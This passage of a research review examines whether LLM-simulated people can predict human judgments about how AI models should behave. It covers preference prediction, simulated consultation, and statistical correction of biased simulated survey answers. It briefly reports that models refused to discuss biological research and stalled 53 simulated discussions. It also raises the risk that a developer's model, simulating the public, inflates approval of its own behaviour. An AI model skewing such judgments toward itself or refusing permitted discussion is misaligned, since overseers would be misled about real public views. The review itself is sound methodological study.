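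Repeating a dilemma shows how settled people's answers are. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, had 82 people choose between pairs of kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs came up repeatedly, with the patients and their traits reordered so that participants would be less likely to recognize them. People gave their own usual answer 99 percent of the time on the three pairs where nearly everybody favored the same patient, and 86 to 88 percent of the time on the three that divided participants.

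Test-retest agreement is lower than this, because either the first or the second answer may be the unusual one. For the divisive pairs it is roughly 80 percent, or a kappa of about 0.6. Participants in the interview study were about as consistent on political and moral attitudes, at 0.56 and 0.62. So a dilemma that people have never faced need not produce less stable answers than ordinary opinion questions do, which counts against the strongest version of the theory. But the participants who judged the dilemmas saw 60 pairs in every session, so they had plenty of opportunity to settle on a rule.

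Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) looked for such rules in a larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* Its 404 participants completed three to five sessions and changed their answer to a repeated kidney dilemma 6 to 20 percent of the time, more often when it involved more trade-offs. The researchers also fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session. A person's models agreed less when the sessions were further apart, so people were changing how they decided as well as making slips. Some came to rely on fewer of the patients' traits; they may have simplified deliberately or just been tired. Others seemed to vary at random. Prediction error was 5 to 16 percent higher for the least stable participants than for the stable ones.

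### What unsettled answers do to the score

If people have no settled view on a question, their answers are less consistent when they are asked again, and an agent predicts those answers less accurately. Normalized accuracy is the agent's accuracy divided by people's test-retest agreement, so it can rise even when both fall, if agreement falls proportionally more.

Suppose some people have a settled view on the tenant question and always repeat it, while everyone else picks one of the four options at random each time. An agent correctly predicts the answers of 70 percent of the settled people, and the most common answer is right for 40 percent of them. No method can be right more than 25 percent of the time for the people who pick at random. If only a fifth of people are settled, the agent's accuracy is 0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.34, and test-retest agreement is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.40.

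| People with a settled view | Agent's accuracy | Test-retest agreement | Agent, normalized | Most common answer, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | 100% | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 47.5% | 62.5% | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| 20% | 34% | 40% | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| None | 25% | 25% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The agent has exactly as much information about the settled people in the first row as in the third, yet in the third it reaches the well-known score of 0.85 while getting two answers in three wrong. In the last row nobody has a view, so every method scores 1.00, including random guessing. The share of the gap closed is less misleading, because it stays at 50 percent in each of the first three rows. But the gap in the third row is only 12 points, so a small sampling error would change the result a lot, and in the last row there is no gap to measure.

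Memory produces the opposite error. If the nurse makes up her mind while answering and remembers her answer two weeks later, her test-retest agreement will be high, and the agent will look inaccurate for failing to predict an opinion she did not yet have when interviewed. To separate these cases, a researcher has to present the dilemma in different wordings and orders, as well as on different days.

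It also helps to let people say that they can't decide. In part of *Who Gets the Kidney?*, participants could choose to flip a coin between the patients. Four smaller language models never chose this option until the researchers fine-tuned them on human decisions. They then chose it often but mostly in the wrong cases, missing more than three-quarters of those in which people were undecided. An agent could instead give a probability for each option, as Park and colleagues had their simulations do for 200 participants. If a nurse would pick at random among the four answers to the tenant question, the agent should predict 25 percent for each, which it can't do if it has to name one answer.

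## Have simulated people been tested as judges of how AI models should behave?

There seems to be no published study comparing how interview-built agents and the people they represent answer something like the tenant question. So nobody can say how often an agent and its person would agree about what an AI model should do. The closest studies either leave out the comparison or use a different kind of question.

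The nearest is the work of Anthis and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, whose agents interview a person about an AI safety topic and then argue on that person's behalf. They recruited 746 Americans and had them help divide a budget among four priorities. For the topic of AI and privacy, these were consent for the use of personal data, limits on government surveillance, collecting less data, and personal ownership of data. Each participant tried three procedures in random order and rated them:

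| Procedure | Average satisfaction, from 1 to 10 |
|---|---|
| Discuss the budget directly with four AI agents | 7.6 |
| Give an interview, then let an agent join the discussion | 6.9 |
| Give an interview to a single AI model, which writes the budget alone | 6.1 |

According to the paper's summary, agents recovered 68 percent of the difference in satisfaction between the single model and direct participation. That figure matches the results of the questionnaire participants filled in after each procedure. The same calculation gives about 58 percent for the side-by-side comparison at the end and 40 percent for the ratings given along the way.

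None of these percentages measures accuracy. Participants generally agreed that their agent had represented their opinions correctly, but the researchers did not check whether the agent, if asked for a budget in the person's name, would have produced the same budget as the person. People may also be poor judges of how well an agent represents them. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), a study in which people help build an agent to represent them in home energy decisions, warns in its subtitle that participation may drive overtrust. According to its interview script, the study will compare the agent's survey answers with the same person's answers in a follow-up survey. That comparison is missing here, though the study concerns energy rather than AI.

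A comparison of budgets would also have had to account for changes in participants' own preferences. Participants stated their preferred budget before and after each procedure, and the two answers differed by an average of 13.9 percentage points when an agent spoke for them and 15.4 when they spoke for themselves. Some of this change came from persuasion, and some presumably came from the inconsistency people show when asked the same question twice.

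Anthis and colleagues also ran experiments in which simulated people replaced the participants. In 1,000 discussions about how to govern swarms of AI agents, the simulated people were so easily satisfied with a written policy that every discussion ended at the earliest possible round. The researchers switched to budgets because a budget forces people to give something up. In 5,947 budget discussions, simulated people got closer to the result they wanted by telling their agents to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferences in numbers. Agents that spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5 had more influence. A developer who wants to know what people think should therefore collect each simulated answer separately, before any discussion.

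Another 53 discussions never finished because models refused to talk about biological research. A simulation that refuses to discuss dangerous subjects can't show what people think an AI model should say about them.

### Predicting which response a person will prefer

A larger body of work predicts how individuals rate the responses of AI models. Much of it uses PRISM, a public 2024 dataset covering 1,500 people in 75 countries. *PRISM-X* (2026) reports that participants first filled in a survey about themselves, in which they also wrote two to five sentences on how an AI model should behave. Each then wrote a prompt and rated responses from up to four models on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect." The 21 models used dated from 2023, and their responses were supposed to stay under 50 words.

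PRISM includes people's judgments of real model output, which the interview study lacks. But rating a response is different from answering a question about how a model should behave. The nurse might prefer a reply to the tenant because it is short and kind, without considering whether the model should have disclosed the inspection report.

*Learning to Simulate Individuals from Macro Social Signals* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares more than a dozen ways of predicting such judgments. It uses two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, and in the second people choose among four responses. Most of the methods use Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The table gives the share of preferences that some of the methods predicted correctly. Random guessing would be right half the time with two responses and a quarter of the time with four.

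| Method | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B with a plain prompt | 62.4% | 38.9% |
| "Self-report" prompt | 62.7% | 38.5% |
| Persona inferred from past conversations | 63.2% | 40.4% |
| Examples from the person's history | 63.6% | 42.9% |
| Two reward models trained on the dataset in question | 69.1–69.5% | 43.6–44.2% |

A reward model scores responses by how much people are likely to prefer them. Training one on real ratings from the same dataset raised accuracy by about seven points on PRISM and five on Community Alignment. Using personal information in the prompt in more elaborate ways added about one point on PRISM and at most four on Community Alignment. The "self-report" prompt, apparently adapted from the work of Park and colleagues, added almost nothing, but these datasets contain no interviews for it to use.

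Much of the accuracy probably comes from predicting which responses people in general like. Skywork-RM, an off-the-shelf reward model with no training on either dataset, scored 64.7 percent on PRISM, higher than every prompt that used personal information. It is built on a different model, so the comparison is rough. The results also don't include a retest of the raters, so nobody knows whether 70 percent is close to or far below the rate at which they would repeat their own choices.

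Results in the same paper suggest that "judging AI" is not a single skill. Zhao and colleagues trained versions of Qwen3-4B to forecast price movements in prediction markets, where people bet on future events, and then tested whether this helped the model simulate individuals. On OvertonBench, where people rate how well a model's response represents their own view, one version's correlation with real ratings rose from 0.54 to 0.65. On PRISM, the same version's accuracy fell from 62.4 to 53.9 percent, not much better than chance. A second version, which had learned to reason about how groups of people react to news, kept the gain on OvertonBench and did slightly better than the untrained model on PRISM.

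Profiles may help so little partly because people don't follow them when they rate. *Drift* (2025), a paper on personalizing models, points out that the persona a PRISM participant describes may not match the preferences behind that participant's ratings. It also notes that each person supplied at most 50 rated instances, too few to build a reliable model of one rater. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025), the third method in the table, tries to avoid this mismatch by using a person's past conversations instead of a self-description. A language model reads the conversations, speculates about the preferences behind them, and writes a description of the person, which it then uses to judge new responses.

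The statements are also short and ambiguous. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analyzed the 1,500 participants' statements about how an AI model should behave, which average 40 words. Only truthfulness came close to being mentioned by a majority, at 49 percent, and most other values were each mentioned by fewer than a quarter of participants. Those who asked for truthfulness meant different things by it, such as citing sources, deferring to experts or being willing to state unpopular views. Some participants wanted guardrails and others objected to them. When two researchers independently sorted a tenth of the statements by the values in them, their agreement beyond chance was only 0.49. If the nurse had written "it should always be honest," that would rule out telling the tenant that the building is safe, but it would leave open whether the model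 should volunteer the report.

### Predicting how groups answer questions about AI

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an organization that collects public input on AI, has proposed a benchmark whose questions are closer to the subject. In spite of its name, CIP's *The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework* concerns groups rather than specific people. The procedure has three steps:

1. The researcher gives a model a demographic profile, such as urban American women aged 18 to 25, together with that group's real answers to some questions. In CIP's example, 70 percent of the group find an emotional bond with a pet completely acceptable, and 40 percent are neutral about a bond with a fictional character.
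2. The model predicts how the group's answers to a new question are distributed, here whether it is acceptable to form an emotional bond with an AI chatbot.
3. The researcher compares the predicted percentages with the real ones.

CIP wants to know whether models predict accurately, use the context about a group, and do equally well for all groups. The announcement describes the framework but gives no scores.

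The real answers come from Global Dialogues, CIP's regular online consultation with people in more than 70 countries. Zarinah Agnew, CIP's research director, reports that 56.6 percent of respondents trusted AI chatbots and 34.6 percent trusted AI companies. People in Arabic-speaking regions flatly rejected the idea that an AI could be conscious, while those in Southern Europe were open to it. Differences this large should make it easy to catch a model that gives every group the same answer. But the answers are mostly attitudes toward AI, and a person's trust in chatbots is a poor guide to whether they think a chatbot should obey a landlord.

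Small groups will be a problem for the benchmark. Agnew gives totals of about 1,020 respondents for some questions. A sample of that size spread over 70 countries would include very few young urban women from the United States. With 20 of them, the margin of error on "70 percent" would be about 20 points in either direction, so a model could miss the "real" figure by that much without being wrong about the group. Pooling several rounds would help. The scores will also need a simple baseline, such as predicting the overall result for every group, because that baseline has beaten leading models on ordinary opinion surveys.

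### Consulting simulated people before answering

A newer proposal would build simulated people into the AI model itself. In *For Questions of Ought, AI Could Use Some SAGE Advice*, Smitha Milli and colleagues (2026) consider questions about what a person should do or think, which have no agreed correct answer. They argue that the main danger is a model that steers users toward a conclusion instead of helping them reach their own. They propose simulation-augmented generation (SAGE), in which the model consults simulations of individuals from a relevant population. If a user asks whether a country should have mandatory military service, for example, the model might choose the people of that country, and the user can change that choice. The model puts the question to the simulations, combines their judgments into one response, and shows the user whom it consulted and how representative the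 result is.

Querying thousands of simulations for every question would be slow and expensive. Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation*, work out how to query only a few of them and still represent everyone in proportion. Suppose a system has 1,000 simulations and can query 10. Every 100 people then have a claim to one of the ten places. If there is some left-out response that all the members of a group of 200 would score at 0.8 or higher, at least two of the chosen responses must score 0.8 or higher with somebody in the group. In general, with *n* people and *k* places, take any group *S* of at least ℓ × *n*/*k* people and any left-out response *c*. At least ℓ of the chosen responses *o* must satisfy

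highest score for *o* within *S* ≥ lowest score for *c* within *S*.

The selection procedure works like a group purchase. Each person starts with one unit of money, and a place costs *n*/*k*, which is 100 units in the example. The score needed to count as approval starts high and gradually falls. As soon as the people who approve of a response have 100 units left among them, they spend the money and the response gets a place. A group of 200 people with similar views can afford two places.

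The 1,000 simulated people can in turn represent a much larger population, because the number required grows only with the logarithm of the population's size. By the paper's formula, about 9,000 randomly chosen people could represent 8 billion with ten places, if groups must be four percentage points larger to make a claim and the guarantee may fail 5 percent of the time. The guaranteed scores are also lower for the full population than for the people in the sample.

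This guarantee is weaker than "proportional representation" may suggest. A chosen response needs to score well with only one member of the group, and the guarantee doesn't cover groups too small to earn a place. In one of the paper's examples, there were four places, and the question was whether pension fund managers may consider ethics when they invest. About 80 percent of the simulated people said yes. The remaining 20 percent fell short of the quarter needed for one place, so a selection with no dissenters satisfied the guarantee. Two simpler methods selected dissenters but violated the guarantee.

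The guarantee also depends on how faithful the simulations are. Kraiczy and colleagues represent each person's view on a question as an arrow of length 1, and each response as another. The person's score for a response is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The fidelity gap, *α*, is the largest angle between anyone's view and the answer their simulation gives. If every member of a group is within an angle *β* of some left-out response, the chosen responses that the group is owed will lie within *β* + 2*α* of at least one member. The following table works this out for *β* = 20°:

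| Fidelity gap | Lowest score that any simulation's answer gets from its own person | Score guaranteed to the group |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 10° | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| 20° | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 0.17 |

So even when every simulated answer scores at least 0.87 with the person it represents, the guarantee for the group may be close to zero. This guarantee covers the worst case, and the actual selection could be much better. But because the gap is defined by the worst simulation, a single badly simulated person weakens the guarantee for everyone. The calculation also assumes that the system queries every simulation before choosing. To save time, the system would instead predict each simulation's answer, which adds four times the prediction error to the angle.

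Nobody has measured the fidelity gap for such a system. Kraiczy and colleagues had no access to people's scores for the responses, so they treated the simulated answers as the people's real views, which assumes the gap is zero. They simulated 310 Americans who had taken part in an online discussion of the 2024 campus protests, and users of a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. For every number of places from three to ten, their method satisfied the guarantee more often than random selection or a standard clustering method, though less often as the number grew. This is evidence that ten simulations can represent a few hundred others. Kraiczy and colleagues leave open how to choose among simulations that are systematically less faithful for some groups, and they caution against deploying the method without high-fidelity simulations.

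### When the judge is related to the judged

Researchers check simulations against other simulations often enough to cause confusion. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tests a statistical method for correcting ratings from demographic personas. In its experiments on PRISM, language models produced both the "human" ratings and the persona ratings. This is a legitimate way to test the method because the researcher knows the right answer, but it provides no evidence that personas rate AI responses the way people do.

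A more serious circularity arises when a developer uses its own model to simulate the public and then asks the simulated public about that model. Suppose the model would choose "warn" in the tenant question, and 30 percent of real people would too. If the simulation gives the person's own answer 60 percent of the time and otherwise falls back on what the model would do, simulated support for "warn" is

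0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.58.

The developer would conclude that a majority approves of what the model already does. If it then trained the model on these verdicts, it would strengthen the habit and increase the apparent support in the next round. The 60 percent figure is invented, but the Columbia twins did lean toward the model's default answers and toward technology.

A different model might produce a different public, and Li, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *MatrAIx*, show how different. MatrAIx is a system for testing websites, apps and chatbots on simulated users, which it draws from a collection of 8.3 billion persona records. The researchers ran the same tasks with about 1,000 personas on each of three models:

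| Share of simulated users who | GPT 5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| chose a paid plan for Notion, a note-taking app | 75.8% | 23.2% | 93.9% |
| would at least hesitate to buy a board game at a higher price | 98.3% | 27.0% | 83.3% |
| would stop using a chatbot from OpenBB after a test of its honesty | 18.5% | 14.5% | 71.9% |

Two of these models come from the same company, and their results differ most on the Notion plans. Results for the last row, a judgment about an AI system, vary almost as widely as those for a purchase, which range from 23.2 to 93.9 percent. Averaging the models wouldn't help, because the study has no real users to compare with the average. The mean for Notion is 64 percent, but there is no reason to think real users would agree with it.

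The models disagreed about individuals too. Across 88 answers that the researchers could match persona by persona, the median agreement between any two models was practically no better than chance. When asked for their age group, personas on GPT 5.5 and Opus 4.8 gave the one in their own record about 16 percent of the time, no better than guessing, while those on Haiku 4.5 always got it right. In the OpenBB task, however, all three models put four groups of personas, sorted by how trusting they were, in the same order. As with predictions of experiments, simulated users may be more reliable for ranking groups than for estimating each group's level.

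These results show that the verdict depends on the simulating model, but not that a model favors its relatives. Favoritism is harder to establish, as another MatrAIx experiment shows. Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether simulated users had behaved as their persona required, for example by being wordy or avoiding jokes. It passed 91.5 percent of the trials when the users also ran on Opus 4.8, and 79.2 percent when they ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus may just be better at playing a role. GPT-5.6 Sol was not long-winded in any of the 20 trials that called for it, which doesn't look like the result of a biased judge. But with only one judge, the experiment can't separate skill from favoritism.

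In the same experiment, five personas were instructed to be impolite while using an app, and none was. Li and colleagues attribute this to the model's safety training, which overrode the persona. The same training affects how a model judges when to refuse or warn, so a person who thinks AI models should be blunter and less cautious may be especially hard to simulate.

### A test that would settle the matter

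The missing study would start with long interviews of the same people who will later answer the questions. Researchers would write the questions only after the interviews, so that the interviewer couldn't know them and the model's training data couldn't contain them. They would also record the agents' answers before any participant sees the questions. Forty dilemmas like the tenant question would be reasonable.

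The dilemmas would have to divide people, or a baseline that always predicts the most common answer would leave the interview little to add. In the PRISM statements, people seem to disagree about, for example, how strict guardrails should be and how human a model should seem. Many participants also distinguished between what a model should do by default and what it should do on request, so some dilemmas should come in both versions. Each dilemma should force a choice, since simulated people will apparently endorse almost any well-written policy.

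The same people would answer again two weeks later, with some of the dilemmas reworded, because many will have formed a view only when asked. The researchers could then report how much of the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency the agents close. They should report the same measure for a simulation based on demographics and for the model with no information about the person, to show how much of any agreement is just the model's own opinion.

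To detect favoritism, participants and agents could also judge real responses from two companies' models, with the names removed. Agents built on each company's model would judge both sets. Suppose people approve of half the responses from each company, while agents built on company A's model approve of 70 percent of A's and 60 percent of B's. These agents are too lenient by 10 points in general and favor their own side by another 10:

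(70 − 50) − (60 − 50) = 10.

Most of the expense would come from recruiting enough people in each group. Researchers would need roughly 210 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a three-point gap in accuracy between two groups, about the size of the gaps in the interview study. This assumes that agents are right about 60 percent of the time and that their accuracy on 40 questions varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 11 points. A sample as large as Park and colleagues' would include only about 50 members of a group that makes up 5 percent of the population, so the study would have to recruit extra people from small groups. Eight separate groups would require 1,680 people and cost about $100,000 before the retest, at the interview study's rate of $60 each. A cheaper first step would be to ask the 40 questions of some of the 1,052 people who have already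 given interviews, if they consent to this use.

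## How many real answers are needed to check and correct the simulated ones?

Simulated answers cost so little that the obvious remedy for an inaccurate simulation is to collect more of them. This barely helped in Verasight's test, because more answers reduce only one of the two parts of the error:

expected squared error = bias² + variance ÷ *N*

Here *N* is the number of simulated answers, and the bias is the distance between the real average and the average that the simulated answers approach as *N* grows. A larger *N* shrinks only the variance term.

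Suppose 52 percent of the public would choose "disclose" in the tenant question, but the simulated share settles at 60 percent as more answers are generated. With 100 simulated people, the usual margin of error gives a range of about 50 to 70 percent, which includes the true figure. With 10,000, the range is 59 to 61 percent, which excludes it. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) warns against generating too many simulated answers because the range can narrow around the wrong figure.

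### What a simulation is worth in people

A more intuitive way to express bias is the number of real people whose average answer would be equally far off. The average of *n* randomly chosen people typically misses the population's average by σ/√*n*, where σ is the standard deviation of people's answers. In the Columbia mega-study, the twins' average missed the real one by 0.352σ on a typical question. Setting the two equal gives

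*n* = 1 ÷ 0.352² ≈ 8.

So the twins estimated the average answer about as well as eight randomly chosen people would. In a footnote to an earlier draft of their paper, *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, Peng and colleagues (2025) make this conversion and round the result to ten. Even eight is slightly too high, because 0.352 is a plain average of the misses, while σ/√*n* is a root mean square, which gives large misses extra weight. Comparing plain averages on both sides gives about five people.

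In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026) use the same unit for newer models. They asked 16 models what percentage of a population would choose each answer to a question. On 961 questions from older surveys, the models were worth between 6 and 23 respondents. On 250 questions from polls conducted after the models' training ended, they were worth between 7 and 49. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, therefore did about as well as a poll of 49 people, which has a margin of error of 14 points. This is an average, and the model did much worse on some questions. On the older surveys, a tenth of the questions accounted for half of its squared error.

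Adding other models helps only slightly more than adding answers from the same one, because the models mostly make the same errors. On the older surveys, the best model alone was worth 23 respondents, and all 16 models combined with the best possible weights were worth 25. If their errors had been unrelated, together they would have been worth 207.

### Checks before a survey

Models share their errors, so agreement between them is not evidence that they are accurate. When the best model missed by more than five points, the second-best model missed in the same direction 93 percent of the time.

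*Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, 2026) proposes two checks that can reveal some faults before anyone pays for a large survey. The first is for logical consistency, meaning that the simulated averages can all be true at once. If simulated men rate a claim's harmfulness at 2 out of 6 and simulated women at 4, the simulated average person can't rate it at 5. A stricter version requires that a single mix of men and women, such as half and half, reproduce the average rating of every claim on a topic. The second check compares simulated differences between groups with a small survey or with what people who know the subject expect.

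Neumann and colleagues tried both checks on a content moderation task in which models rated how harmful claims were to particular groups. To test logical consistency, they ran 96 combinations of six models, four prompts and four divisive topics, such as abortion and immigration. Only 12 combinations passed when the average had to lie between the men's and women's ratings for at least 80 percent of the claims, and 19 passed the stricter version.

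Men and women should agree about a claim such as "A circle is round" and differ over claims about abortion, but none of the nine models tested met both expectations. The GPT-3.5 models tended to exaggerate gender differences on uncontroversial topics, while newer ones such as GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini understated them on divisive topics. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on human ratings of 40 claims brought its group differences into line with expectations and with the survey. But its pass rate on the easier consistency check fell to 19 percent, from 44 percent with prompting alone, and no model or method passed every check.

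A simulation that fails these checks is probably not worth running a survey for, but one that passes may still be badly wrong. For example, if it rated every claim one point too high for everybody, the average would still lie between the groups and the differences between them would be correct. The consistency check also matters less for agents built from interviews, because a researcher can average their answers instead of asking a model to simulate the average person.

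### Simulate everyone, ask a random few

Detecting a bias that affects everybody requires real answers to the question itself, and the same answers can then correct it. The statistical method for this is called prediction-powered inference. David Broska, Michael Howes and Austin van Loon applied it to simulated participants in 2025 under the name "mixed subjects design", which Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, explain and assess. The researcher simulates everyone, asks a random few the same question, and uses the few to correct the rest:

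estimate = average of all simulated answers + average of (real answer − simulated answer) among the people asked

In symbols, with *N* simulated answers *f*, and *n* people who give real answers *Y*:

θ̂ = (1/*N*) Σ *f*ⱼ + (1/*n*) Σ (*Y*ᵢ − *f*ᵢ)

Suppose 60 percent of all agents choose "disclose". The researcher asks 200 of the people they represent. Of these people, 50 percent choose it, compared with 57 percent of their agents. The agents' answers overstate support by 7 points, so the corrected estimate is 60 − 7 = 53 percent.

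It may seem odd that the result isn't simply 50 percent, the figure from the real answers. The same estimate can be written as

θ̂ = average real answer + λ × (average of all simulated answers − average simulated answer of the people asked),

with λ = 1. A general bias in the agents affects both simulated averages equally and drops out. What remains shows that the 200 people were, by chance, somewhat less inclined to disclose than the rest, so the estimate moves up from 50.

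How far it should move depends on how well the agents track real differences between people, and the weight λ controls this. With many simulated answers, the variance of the estimate is Var(*Y* − λ*f*)/*n*. The best weight is λ = *r* × σ_Y/σ_f, where *r* is the between-person correlation and the two σ's are the spreads of the real and simulated answers. With that weight,

variance = (1 − *r*²) × variance of the real sample alone,

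so *n* real respondents are worth *n* ÷ (1 − *r*²). For 200 real respondents, the correlations reported for digital twins give the following:

| Between-person correlation | Where researchers found it | What 200 real respondents become worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | Economic games, interview-built agents | 202 |
| 0.20 | Columbia mega-study | 208 |
| 0.56 | Personality traits, interview-built agents | 291 |
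| 0.60 | Slightly above the best result on the German panel | 312 |

The formula doesn't include the simulation's bias, so a simulation that is 20 points off on average but correctly predicts who leans which way is more useful here than one that gets the average right but predicts individuals at random. In the mega-study, personal data improved the correlation but not the accuracy, so it should help most when real answers are used to correct simulated ones. Even for this use, raising the correlation from 0.145 with demographics to 0.197 with the full record increases the effective sample size of 200 respondents only from 204 to 208.

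People's inconsistency also limits the gain. If answers given two weeks apart correlate at 0.6, even an agent that knew everyone's settled views perfectly would correlate with a single round of answers at only √0.6 ≈ 0.77. With that agent's predictions, 200 respondents would give an estimate as precise as 500 would without them.

The formula assumes that simulated answers are practically unlimited. That is reasonable for demographic simulations, but every interview-built agent requires an interview. If the *N* simulated people include the *n* who give real answers, *r*² in the formula is replaced by *r*² × (1 − *n*/*N*). With the 1,052 agents of the interview study and *r* = 0.6, 200 real respondents then give the precision of 282 instead of 312.

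### Gains so far

The gains in actual studies have been small. In the test closest to the tenant question, Broska and his coauthors combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones. According to Hullman and colleagues, the combined data were at most as informative as 11,275 human decisions.

*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tested the correction with 100 real answers to each of three questions, about daily calories, living standards and the Supreme Court. Averaged over the questions, the uncorrected simulations missed the real figure by 35 to 86 percent of its value, depending on the method. Correction with the best weight reduced this error to between 3 and 5 percent. Most of the improvement came from the real answers, because the best weights averaged between 0.05 and 0.3, which made the corrected estimate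 mostly the plain average of those answers. The simulation added 1 to 14 percent to the effective sample size.

Giving the simulation full weight (λ = 1) reduced the effective sample size by 32 to 43 percent on average because it increased the variance. If *r* = 0.2 and real and simulated answers are equally spread out, the formula gives a variance 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 1.6 times as large. An estimate from 200 real respondents is then only as precise as one from 125 respondents without the simulation.

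A language model may not be the best source of predictions. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) estimated averages for 83 opinion and health questions, using predictions based only on demographic and economic facts. Conventional statistical models trained on real answers increased the effective sample size by about 7 to 12 percent, while the best language models increased it by less than 3 percent. But a language model can make predictions without earlier answers to a question, which is useful when the question is new. On self-rated health, GPT-5-mini's predictions correlated with real answers at 0.44, and a statistical model needed about 1,000 real answers to do as well.

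Bang and colleagues use a simpler method, pooling, which counts a simulation worth *w* respondents as *w* extra people in the average, so a survey of *n* people becomes worth *n* + *w*. With *w* = 8 and *r* = 0.2, as in the mega-study, both methods make 200 respondents worth 208. Pooling makes 20 respondents worth 28 and 2,000 worth 2,008, while the correction makes them worth 21 and 2,083. Pooling is therefore better for very small surveys, but it leaves some of the bias in the estimate. It also requires a value of *w* from similar questions, and nobody has measured one for questions like the tenant one.

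### Small groups need their own answers

A correction based on everyone removes the average error, which may differ greatly from the error for a particular group. Suppose the agents overstate support for disclosure by 8 points among 95 percent of the population and understate it by 10 points among the other 5 percent. The overall estimate is then 0.95 × 8 − 0.05 × 10 = 7.1 points too high. Subtracting 7.1 points from everyone's figure nearly fixes the estimate for the majority but leaves the minority's estimate 17.1 points too low instead of 10.

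The error can grow for large groups too. When Krsteski and colleagues applied one overall correction to the calorie estimates, the error for women rose from 4.6 to 7.3 percent. It fell in the other six groups they examined, including men, whose error dropped from 13.9 to 8.7 percent.

The remedy is to calculate the correction from the group's own real answers, but a random sample of 200 contains only about ten members of a group that makes up 5 percent of the population. Ten people give a margin of error of 31 points, and a correlation of 0.6 reduces it only to 25. The next table gives the approximate number of real answers needed from each group, for a question that divides the group evenly:

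| Margin of error | Real answers alone | With *r* = 0.2 | With *r* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 96 | 92 | 61 |
| 5 points | 384 | 369 | 246 |
| 3 points | 1,067 | 1,024 | 683 |

A developer would need almost 2,000 real answers to get a five-point margin of error in each of eight groups, even at the higher correlation. The developer would also have to measure the correlation within each group, because a simulation that predicts well overall may predict poorly for a small group.

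A partial shortcut is to put a poll's real overall result in the prompt. Bang and colleagues did this when asking for the results of twenty demographic and political groups, and Claude Fable 5.2's estimates were worth 163 members of a group, up from 27 without the overall result. This works because a model usually makes much the same error for a group as for the whole population, so the overall result reveals most of the group's error. In the example above, the two errors have opposite signs, so the shortcut would probably make the minority's estimate worse. The figure of 163 is an average for one American poll, so it doesn't show which groups the method fails for.

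### When the correction fails

The people asked must be a random sample of the simulated population, or the researcher must be able to weight them to represent it. If people who distrust AI decline a survey about AI, their views are missing from both the real answers and the correction. Wei and Zhu point out that the method does not correct for nonresponse, which matters a great deal when the cumulative response rate is 3 percent, as in Pew's panel.

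The researcher must also simulate the people who were asked and those who weren't in the same way. Suppose the 200 people asked are simulated from two-hour interviews, and everyone else only from their age, sex and party. The errors in the interview-based simulations are then weak evidence of the errors in the demographic ones, and subtracting the interview-based errors from the demographic results can add bias.

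The model must not have learned from the answers used to correct it. If a researcher fine-tunes a model on 200 people's answers and then measures its errors on the same 200, the errors will look smaller than they are, and the correction will be too small. Rewriting the prompt until the agents match those people has the same effect. Krsteski and colleagues tried different ways of dividing 1,000 real answers between fine-tuning and correction, and the error was lowest when 200 went to fine-tuning and 800 to correction.

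With very few real answers, both the correction and its margin of error are unreliable. Hullman and colleagues ask whether a researcher with enough real answers to estimate the bias well would be just as happy using those answers alone. When *r* is 0.2, the researcher usually would be. At 0.6, the correction may be worthwhile if respondents are expensive.

Each correction also applies to only one question. The agents overstate support for disclosing a mold report by 7 points, but their error on a dilemma about medical advice may be different. An automated researcher that keeps writing new dilemmas would need new human answers to each of them. The same people can answer many questions in one sitting, however. Bang and colleagues compared two ways of using 50 interviews per question. Asking 50 people every question and pooling their answers with Claude Fable 5.2 was equivalent to having 81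 respondents per question. Asking 100 people half the questions each, and having the model predict the other half from their answers, was equivalent to having 72.

The method corrects averages but doesn't change the individual simulated answers. If the nurse's agent chose "warn" and she would have chosen "disclose", its answer is still "warn" after the correction.

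## Can a prediction of someone's answer carry the authority of the answer itself?

Suppose researchers built agents that matched people's answers as often as people repeat them. The average participant in the interview study repeated her answer to about 119 of 150 questions after two weeks, so the nurse's agent would also match about 119 of hers. The nurse and her agent would each depart from her original answers on about 31 questions. If the nurse changes an answer, the new one normally replaces the old one because the opinion is hers to change, but a different answer from her agent is an error.

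A surgeon who could predict almost perfectly that a patient would agree to an operation would still have to ask, and a country would still have to hold an election even if a model could predict every ballot. A prediction can indicate what people want, but it can't give the surgeon permission or decide the election. Whether this matters for the tenant question depends on how the developer will use the answer.

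### Measuring, forecasting and deciding

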